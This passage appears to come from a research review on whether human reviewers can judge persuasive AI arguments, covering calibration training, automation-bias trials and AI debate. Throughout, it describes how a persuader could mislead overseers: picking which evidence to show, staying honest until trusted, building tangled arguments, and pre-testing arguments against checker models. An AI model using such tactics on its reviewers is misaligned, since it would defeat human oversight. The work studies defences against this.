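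Feedback can also mislead people who pay close attention to it. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early 20th-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease.

Reviewers are unlikely to cause their own successes in this way, but they may count failures as successes. Suppose nobody discovers 30 of the 60 convincing falsehoods. The reviewer's record will show that 110 of the 140 convincing arguments were sound, or 79%, so performance feedback based on it would wrongly reassure them that their usual 80% was about right.

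Hogarth and colleagues argue that people tend to assume the setting they trained in matches the one where they later make judgments, partly because this assumption is simple and often good enough. Even someone who suspects a mismatch may not know how to correct for it. A reviewer who has never knowingly met a skilled persuader has no obvious way to tell that 80% should be lowered to 57% rather than to 70% or 40%.

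### Selected evidence

A persuader can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose researchers have run ten experiments on a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each experiment has a 70% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A reviewer who sees three results picked at random, all supporting the claim, should be 93% sure of it.

Now suppose a persuader knows all ten results and shows three favourable ones whenever there are at least three. There will almost certainly be that many if the claim is true, but there will also be that many 62% of the time if it is false. The reviewer should then be only 62% sure, even though they have seen the same three results and all of them are real. The right confidence depends on how someone chose the evidence, and the reviewer may be unable to tell this from the evidence itself.

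People do not adjust enough for hearing only one side, even when they know that they are. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short accounts of legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments. Some of the predictors read only one side's, though the researchers repeatedly told them that the jurors had read both. The arguments added no new facts, and a reader could easily have guessed what the other side would say.

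| What predictors saw | Average predicted votes for the plaintiff, written arguments | Average predicted votes for the plaintiff, filmed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's side only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's side only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

In the filmed version, actors playing lawyers spoke for nearly four minutes each, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to 5. Predictors who had seen one side were also more confident than those who had seen both. Their 90% ranges were about 0.7 votes narrower, but their predictions were less accurate or no better. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is when hearing the other side matters most.

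Brenner and colleagues think people's confidence depends mainly on how well the information fits together. Arguments from one side usually agree with one another, and adding the other side's arguments introduces conflict. That would also explain why Oskamp's psychologists grew more confident as they read a case history whose details mostly pointed the same way. A persuader who presents a coherent case may therefore both change the reviewer's opinion and make the reviewer surer of it.

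Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found a similar weakness in a game where one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players tended to reveal what was favourable to them and withhold the rest. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they see often enough what was withheld.

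### Why steadier judgment may not help

The Good Judgment Project's course improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, but a skilled persuader exploits bias. Satopää and colleagues point out that anyone who knows enough about a forecaster's habits and priorities can in principle predict that forecaster's bias. A persuader can therefore plan how to use it.

Suppose five reviewers each judge an argument with a typical random error of 10 percentage points. Their individual judgments have an average squared error of 100, and averaging the five cuts it to 20. If a persuader pushes all five upwards by 20 points, the average squared error of one judgment is 400 + 100 = 500, and averaging cuts it only to 420. Training that reduces noise will also make the reviewers agree more closely, so an organisation that relies on disagreement to flag arguments for another look may get less warning.

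### Failing to find a flaw

Considering the opposite looks like a better defence because it directs attention to a particular argument. But the persuader may know more than the reviewer and may already have removed every flaw the reviewer knows enough to notice.

Finding no objection is then very weak evidence that an argument is sound. In the earlier example, the reviewer who could find an objection to only 20% of unsound arguments should have been just 53% sure that an argument was sound after finding none. That reviewer also wrongly objects to 10% of sound arguments, so if the persuader's editing lowers the 20% to 10%, the search provides no information and the reviewer should stay at 50%.

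Looking for flaws in a persuasive message may make people more certain of the opinion it gave them. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on people's certainty about their opinions, describes a 2004 experiment by Rucker and Petty on people whom an advertisement had persuaded. Those who had tried hard to think of the message's negative aspects were more certain of their new opinion than those who had considered only the positive ones, presumably because they felt that their opinion had passed a test. Unlike the disputed backfire effect, this does not depend on how difficult the search felt, since people only have to notice that they looked for problems and still agreed.

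The review also finds that people who are more certain tend to examine new information less closely and are harder to persuade later. A reviewer who failed to find a flaw could therefore become harder to correct. People who resist a message but struggle to refute it become less certain of the view they kept, so a reviewer who rightly rejects an argument could still come to doubt that judgment. Most of these experiments concerned products and policies with no correct opinion, so they show how certainty changes but not how often it is misplaced.

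### Deferring to the persuader

Lower self-confidence makes people more likely to rely on someone else. In Sieck and Arkes's jury experiment, people who received the enhanced feedback consulted the equation more often than the control group did. They also agreed with it more, in 87% of cases compared with 78%. One participant explained that when they had "absolutely no clue", they went with the equation.

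This improved their accuracy because the equation was right about three quarters of the time. If people agree with an adviser that accurate equally often whether it is right or wrong, raising their agreement from 78% to 87% should raise their accuracy from 64% to 68.5%, close to what the experiment found. If the adviser were wrong three quarters of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 36% to 31.5%.

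A reviewer assessing an AI system's argument may have no adviser other than that system. Calibration feedback covers the reviewer's errors but not the system's, so it could lower reviewers' trust in themselves while leaving their trust in the system unchanged. If people decide whose judgment to follow partly by comparing the two levels of trust, as Sieck and Arkes assume, the system gains influence without becoming more reliable.

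Experts may be less vulnerable to this than students. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment in which people guessed which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 years. The researchers gave everyone a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, followed the rule less, and did worse than people who knew little. In another study, emergency doctors used a proven aid for diagnosing heart disease on only 2.8% of patients once it became optional. Overconfidence hurt the baseball fans because it made them reluctant to follow a good rule, but the same reluctance would protect an expert from a misleading adviser. Before an organisation trains its experts to defer more, it should make sure that whatever they will defer to is reliable.

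### Judging the source instead of the argument

Defenders of training can reply that reviewers do not need to win an argument against the persuader, because they can ask how often convincing arguments from this source, or from sources like it, have turned out to be sound. The Good Judgment Project taught this kind of comparison-class judgment. A reviewer who knows that 57% of a source's convincing arguments were sound can give the next one a 57% chance of being sound without finding a flaw in it. A persuader who knows the subject better than the reviewer has no obvious way to counter this, since the estimate does not depend on understanding the subject.

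The record would not need to be long. Suppose an organisation picks 20 of the persuader's convincing arguments at random and pays for a full check of each. It should expect about 11 to be sound. There is only about a 3% chance that it would find 16 or more, the result one would expect from an honest source. The checks must be thorough, because otherwise the organisation will record convincing falsehoods as successes. The choice must also be random, because checking only suspicious arguments would make the source look worse than it is.

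Checked cases could also provide the training material. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind learning environments. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated process produce one outcome after another instead of describing the process to them. The participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Reviewers could similarly judge a long series of a persuader's past arguments and learn after each one whether it was sound.

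Brenner and colleagues' last experiment gives the reply some support. They asked some students who had seen one side of a case to rate whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger, without having to come up with any of those arguments. The gap between the predictions of people who had seen opposite sides fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the main problem seems to have been that they had not thought about it until the question made them. The experiment measured bias in predicting votes, and nobody had designed the arguments to deceive, so the question might help less against a skilled persuader.

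*Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice* (Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest opposing evidence. People in its experiments estimated health risks, such as the chance that a drug addict has HIV, after seeing experts' advice and a description of the samples behind it. The advice strongly affected their estimates whether the samples were valid or seriously biased. This happened even when people believed the advice was invalid, and even after the researchers had fully explained the problem. Skill with numbers made no difference.

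So knowing that a source is unreliable may not stop people from using what it tells them. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, similarly reports that investors go on following stock-market gurus who predict no better than chance. But a source's record gives people a figure to use instead, which they may lack if they learn only that a piece of advice is worthless. An organisation can also take the decision away from the individual, for example by ruling that no argument from a certain source, however good it looks, counts as more than 57% likely to be sound until somebody has checked it.

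A harder problem is that a source may behave inconsistently. If it argues honestly in 19 of every 20 cases, about 79% of its convincing arguments will be sound, and its record will look almost the same as an honest source's. The other cases may be the ones that matter most. A new version of an AI system may also behave differently from the version that produced the record, and the reviewer would then be like the personnel manager who did not know that the applicants had changed. The reviewer also cannot use a record, or recalibration, to identify which convincing arguments are false.

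### What each side predicts

Researchers could test whether the sceptics are right by giving reviewers a mixture of honest and misleading arguments and recording their confidence in sound and unsound ones separately. If the sceptics are right, an ordinary calibration course will lower reviewers' confidence in all the arguments by about the same amount, without making them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. The course would then help when misleading arguments are common and do harm when they are rare. Reviewers who had also searched for flaws and found none would be more confident in the misleading arguments than reviewers who had not searched.

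If the defenders are right, reviewers who receive feedback on a particular source will lower their confidence in that source more than in others, even when they can't fault its arguments and on subjects the feedback did not cover.

The most demanding test would use a source that argues honestly while reviewers receive feedback, then begins to mislead them afterwards. The sceptics would expect these reviewers to do worse than those who had no feedback, because they have learned to trust the source. The defenders would expect the reviewers to recover only if random checks continue, and the harm would depend on how many misleading arguments they accepted before the checks revealed the change.

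## How do people judge persuasive AI arguments, and does training or prompting help?

AI systems can now change people's opinions more than champion debaters can, and people seem largely unable to tell the systems' accurate claims from their inaccurate ones. People tend to follow an AI system more often when it explains its answers, including when it is wrong. Training and prompts meant to protect people have had mixed results. The most promising result with professionals came from showing doctors, case by case, how much to trust the AI's advice.

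It matters who took part in each experiment and why the AI was wrong. Many experiments tested members of the public, who may judge arguments differently from experts. An AI may give wrong advice by accident, because researchers planted an error, or because its task is to win the argument. Someone who learns to catch accidental mistakes may still miss an error that a skilled persuader has hidden.

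### More persuasive than champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

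The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

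| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

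The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

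The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05).

A persuader might do even better by tailoring arguments to each reviewer, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages that matched people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

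These experiments measured opinions on policy questions, which have no correct answer, so they can't show how often people would accept a false conclusion. The participants also had no duty to look for errors. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help an evaluator who has to approve or reject an argument the same week.

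### What persuasive explanations do to accuracy and confidence

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy using questions with known answers. In the study, 320 members of the public made 20 predictions each. Half of the participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from an AI system that was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each explanation supported the system's actual prediction, so the explanations were not designed to mislead.

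Marusich and colleagues found no clear sign that more persuasive explanations made people less accurate or worse calibrated, although they had expected both. People did follow the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was less certain, and extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing.

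People can follow a mostly accurate system more often without becoming more accurate if they also follow more of its mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow it in 85% of those cases and in 65% of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.70.

If an explanation raises those figures to 88% and 72%, their accuracy is

0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.70.

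Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. People with explanations followed more of the AI's right predictions, but they also followed more of its wrong ones, and the second increase was at least as large as the first. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The finding on calibration is less reassuring than it sounds. Marusich and colleagues measured only whether people were right more often when they felt surer. This measure would not reveal general overconfidence, which was also a limit of the trial with medical interns. Participants also learned after each choice whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice when the explanations were misleading them. Reviewers of technical arguments seldom get this feedback.

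Explanations meant to deceive may do more harm. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Does access to the evidence help?

Reviewers might resist a convincing explanation if they can look at the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 members of the public eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's true-or-false verdict and stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the errors were the system's own. People could open two documents the system had used, then accept the verdict or choose to do more research.

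One group saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third group read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

| What people read | Followed correct verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
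| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI or how confident they were in their decisions. Warren and colleagues think that having the evidence readily available made up for differences between the explanations. People said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages instead, only 10 to 28% of people followed the links.

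However, everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how much the evidence protected them. People could also turn down a verdict without saying whether it was wrong, which is easier than rejecting an argument and defending the decision.

The drop in how much evidence people read matters more for reviewers. Just over half of the people who read an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who read no explanation. A persuader could use a fluent explanation to make checking seem unnecessary.

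A persuader could also choose the documents. Warren and colleagues told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable and hid its sources. Some participants looked for clues to its quality and took statistics as a good sign, but anyone can add statistics to a misleading document.

Professionals can also put too much weight on cited evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without an AI system. The AI raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. But when the physicians were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if no cited source seemed to support the AI, and only 35% of the time if one did.

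Supporting citations also made physicians more willing to accept good advice. When physicians started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But their acceptance of bad advice rose even more, from 8% to 65%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 26 percentage points to 12 and physicians became less selective.

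But the physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to say it did. The figures therefore don't prove that the citations caused the change.

### Experts who receive faulty advice

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged questions about tutoring with help from an AI system. When the system gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 76% of the time. When the system gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Written arguments may therefore weaken experts' advantage, but the lack of a significant difference is not good evidence that the advantage has disappeared.

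*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect among radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, and gave them suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
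|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The supposed AI had given them only a category, with no argument for it. The design resembles a source that is honest until people trust it and then misleads them. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions added to the harm.

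Learning about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

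According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The group given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points there.

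Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. Doctors who hadn't taken it might have done worse. The errors were deliberate, but the researchers did not try to make them as convincing as possible, so errors designed to persuade might have misled more doctors.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove this harm.

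### Calibrating people before they see the advice

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing whether better-calibrated people use AI advice more wisely. In the study, members of the public used facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

They first compared three calibration methods with 241 people who had no AI advice:

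- Considering the opposite: before stating their confidence, people named facts that favoured the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong.
- Betting: people could stake up to ten coins on each prediction.
- Feedback: people made 20 practice predictions, learning after each one whether they were right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart of their calibration.

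People who considered the opposite or received feedback were better calibrated than people who did neither. All three methods improved accuracy, and considering the opposite took the most mental effort. People who had no help were the worst calibrated, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who considered the opposite or received feedback did.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback on people who received AI advice. Of 117 new participants, 57 did the practice session and 60 did not. Everyone made a prediction, stated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right 75% of the time. It offered no arguments, and its errors were accidental.

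The people who had received feedback rejected less of the AI's correct advice, but they did not accept significantly less of its wrong advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer was given with more confidence, their own or the AI's. This is sensible if the AI reports its confidence honestly, but an AI trying to persuade them can claim to be 99% sure of a wrong answer.

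Ma and colleagues also found that feedback increased errors when the AI's confidence did not match its accuracy. In most of those cases, the AI was probably hesitant but right. In the set of 20 questions they describe for their first experiment, the AI was hesitant but right on six and confident but wrong on only one. If the later test had the same mix, the extra errors mostly came from people ignoring good advice because the AI sounded unsure. The finding is therefore not direct evidence that calibration backfires against an overconfident AI, because we can't tell from one question how people would respond to a source that is often confident and wrong.

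The people who received feedback also finished with more correct answers, but calibration may not be the only reason. They were already more accurate before they saw any advice, and they had practised on 20 extra questions with the answers supplied. Like the medical interns who learned to read X-rays, they may simply have become better at the task.

Talking to the AI could also undo the benefit of calibration training. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment tends to move towards the confidence an AI system states. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice but accepted slightly less of its wrong advice. These are only correlations, but they fit Ma and colleagues' result. Better calibration seems to go with accepting more advice, both correct and wrong.

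### Committing to a judgment first

Designers of decision aids sometimes make people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, hoping this makes them think the problem through. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, compared an AI system that gave clinicians a first opinion with one that gave a second opinion. Clinicians made better diagnoses with either system than with ordinary reference material. This is an overall result, so the two systems could still have differed in the cases where the AI was wrong.

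*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) gives some reason to suspect such a difference. Physicians in its experiments rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI, which was making its own mistakes rather than trying to mislead them. When wrong suggestions influenced them, it was mostly because they had seen the AI's output early and with little help interpreting it.

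People who commit to an opinion early can still be persuaded to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded participants' opinions before each conversation, yet 48% of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study also made their own predictions first and still accepted some wrong advice.

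Neither experiment included people who skipped the first judgment, so stating an opinion beforehand might have reduced the AI's influence somewhat. An organisation could also record what reviewers thought before they read an argument, to see how far it changed their views and check large changes more closely.

### General warnings and specific ones

Telling people that a message comes from an AI system does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Marusich and colleagues describe a more encouraging 2025 study, in which Bo, Wan and Anderson tested ways to help people decide when to rely on an AI system for logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Disclaimers that stayed in view tended to improve these decisions. Other methods reduced misplaced trust but made people slower.

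Warnings about particular pieces of advice may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such warnings with 72 doctors who had training in AI. As in the trial with 44 doctors, each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, this half also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average output of three AI models from different families.

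The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Qazi and colleagues cannot say how much each cue contributed, because the same doctors received both. The traffic light seems more useful in principle because, unlike most calibration feedback, it suggests which recommendation to doubt. The average accuracy figure indicates only how much to trust ChatGPT in general.

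However, the traffic light makes doctors depend on other AI models to catch errors that the doctors miss. Those models may catch a mistake that researchers insert into a recommendation, but an argument that a persuader has already tested against similar models could fool them too. A green light beside a false claim might then make doctors trust the claim more.

### Inoculation against misleading techniques

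Inoculation prepares people for misinformation by warning them about misleading techniques or showing them weakened examples. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, review earlier research in which inoculation helped people resist later falsehoods. They also cite evidence that lessons on common fallacies help people detect fake news. But a teacher has to anticipate the techniques people will face, and the protection often doesn't carry over to other kinds of misinformation.

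This approach may work poorly against persuasive AI. The systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used fewer words of exaggerated certainty than the human persuaders did, and persuaded people with many factual claims. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, neutral explanations clearly increased people's reliance on the AI, but the most exaggerated ones did not clearly increase it. People taught to spot emotional language and exaggeration would find little to catch in either case.

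Reviewers might benefit more from being taught that a long list of unchecked claims is weak evidence, however fluent it is. They could pick a few claims at random and check them thoroughly before judging the whole argument. This is a guess based on how the AI persuaded people, since neither experiment tested such a lesson.

### Learning from an AI that argues for the truth

People might become better judges of false claims by discussing them with an honest AI system. Rani and colleagues tested this with 67 members of the public in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake, discussed them with an AI system that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

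Discussing items with the AI raised people's accuracy on those items by an average of 21 percentage points, and people who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But these gains did not carry over to new items. By the fourth week, people's accuracy on the new items they judged alone at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they talked to the AI, fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance.

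Rani and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because people came to depend on the AI, but they acknowledge that tiredness within a session may explain part of it. The study had no group that judged the same news items without ever using the AI, so it can't separate these explanations from boredom with the task. Of the 105 people who began, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks, so those who remained may have been unusual. The lack of lasting improvement is better established than the decline.

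The pattern of errors is still worrying because people seem to have lost some of their ability to tell real items from fake ones, at least during the session. They became worse at recognising fake items but no worse at recognising real ones. If they had only become more willing to call everything real, they should also have got more of the real items right.

How the AI talked to people may have affected their accuracy. Those whose AI asked more guiding questions tended to be more accurate at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose AI gave away the answer at once tended to be less accurate (−0.31). Rani and colleagues think questions may encourage people to reason for themselves. Another possible explanation is that the AI asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

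Reviewers who use an honest AI can fall into the habit of agreeing with it. In this experiment, participants were nearly always right to change their minds in response to the AI, because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong. Participants therefore had no chance to practise telling a sound correction from a convincing mistake.

### The missing test

None of these experiments gave people calibration training, or asked them to consider the opposite, before an AI system argued for a false conclusion. Ma and colleagues tested calibration feedback with an AI that gave no arguments, and tested considering the opposite without an AI. The doctors in the two trials faced deliberate errors, but their training covered AI rather than how often their own confident judgments were wrong.

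We can therefore only infer how well calibration training or considering the opposite would protect experts against a misleading AI. The closest result for calibration training is discouraging, because feedback did not clearly reduce people's acceptance of wrong advice even when the AI gave no reasons and was not trying to mislead them. The effect of considering the opposite is harder to predict. It could expose a weak argument, but an AI that writes 300 words in a second can answer most objections as fast as a reviewer thinks of them.

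## Is it better to give evaluators the opposing case than to ask them to imagine it?

An AI system can supply counterarguments that an evaluator fails to think of, either by arguing the other side in a debate or by acting as a devil's advocate that challenges whichever view is winning. In two experiments, people judged claims more accurately after an AI debate. People who instead heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, did not improve. But the gains from debate were modest, and in another experiment people who read a debate were right only about half the time. None of these experiments compared giving people an opposing case with asking them to think of one, so they provide only indirect evidence.

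### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, argue for different answers to a question that the judge cannot easily answer. They criticise each other's claims for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors. The system that convinced the judge would earn a reward.

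The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check two. A judge who picks two steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. If an opponent knows where the error is and points to it, the judge only has to check that step.

Giving evaluators the opposing case works only if the opponent can find the error and the evaluator can recognise it when the opponent points it out. An argument may be so tangled that an opponent who knows the conclusion is false still can't say which step fails. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument and have proposed more complicated debate rules to deal with it.

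### Who finds the flaw?

Reviewers who consider the opposite have to find the flaw in an argument themselves. In a debate, the opponent looks for the flaw and the reviewer decides whether it is real, which is usually easier. But an opponent whose job is to object will object to sound arguments too, so the reviewer can't tell whether an argument is sound from the fact that the opponent objected. The debate helps only if objections to unsound arguments convince the reviewer more often than objections to sound ones.

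Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and a reviewer rejects an argument whenever an objection to it seems convincing. The first row of the table describes the reviewer from an earlier example, who can find objections to only 20% of unsound arguments. All the rows are made up.

| Source of objections | Unsound arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
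| The reviewer alone | 20% | 10% | 55% |
| Good critic | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Weak critic | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Misleading critic | 30% | 70% | 30% |

A weak critic is worse than none in this example, because its objections are equally convincing whether or not the argument is sound. It could also make reviewers too confident in arguments that withstand its weak objections. A misleading critic could deliberately raise poor objections to an argument so that reviewers accept it.

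Even an honest critic may make the same mistakes as the first system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that offers a reason for a different answer when the user seems to trust it too much. It takes that reason from ten answers the model has already generated, if any of them differ. If all ten contain the same mistake, the assistant has no counterargument, although this is when the user most needs one.

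### Debate compared with a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, June 2025) tested 68 Americans with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks.

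Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of discussion with AI. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for a verdict the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time. The AI could cite both reliable and misleading articles. Participants could question the AI but could not open the articles.

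| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, before and after | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Brier score (0–1), before and after | 0.272, 0.231 | 0.266, 0.335 |
| Sessions in which mainstream judges went from right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. It also improved the Brier score, but judges were still overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure.

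The comparison has a serious weakness because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 participants completed the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges began with about the same accuracy, so they probably did not know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

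An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. From the figures Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it did not. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right in a share q of cases, it would match the debate when

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q) = 0.70,

which gives a q of about 70%. Debate would then be the better choice against an adviser that is often wrong or trying to mislead, but not against one that is right 90% of the time.

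In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided the selection problem by giving each person only one task. Across their five experiments, 507 non-experts judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether a market for supersonic passenger flights ever existed. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o.

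Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people choose at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points, more than half of the gain. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the other group about 80, so the final difference between them could be due to chance.

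Combining several judges' answers seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues (2026) grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer brought no further gain. An organisation with several reviewers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately.

### When people already know the AI's answer

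A reviewer will often know which conclusion the AI favours before seeing any opposing case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Confirmation bias*, using a method based partly on the original experiments on considering the opposite. Their study is the closest test of whether giving reviewers the opposing reasons helps.

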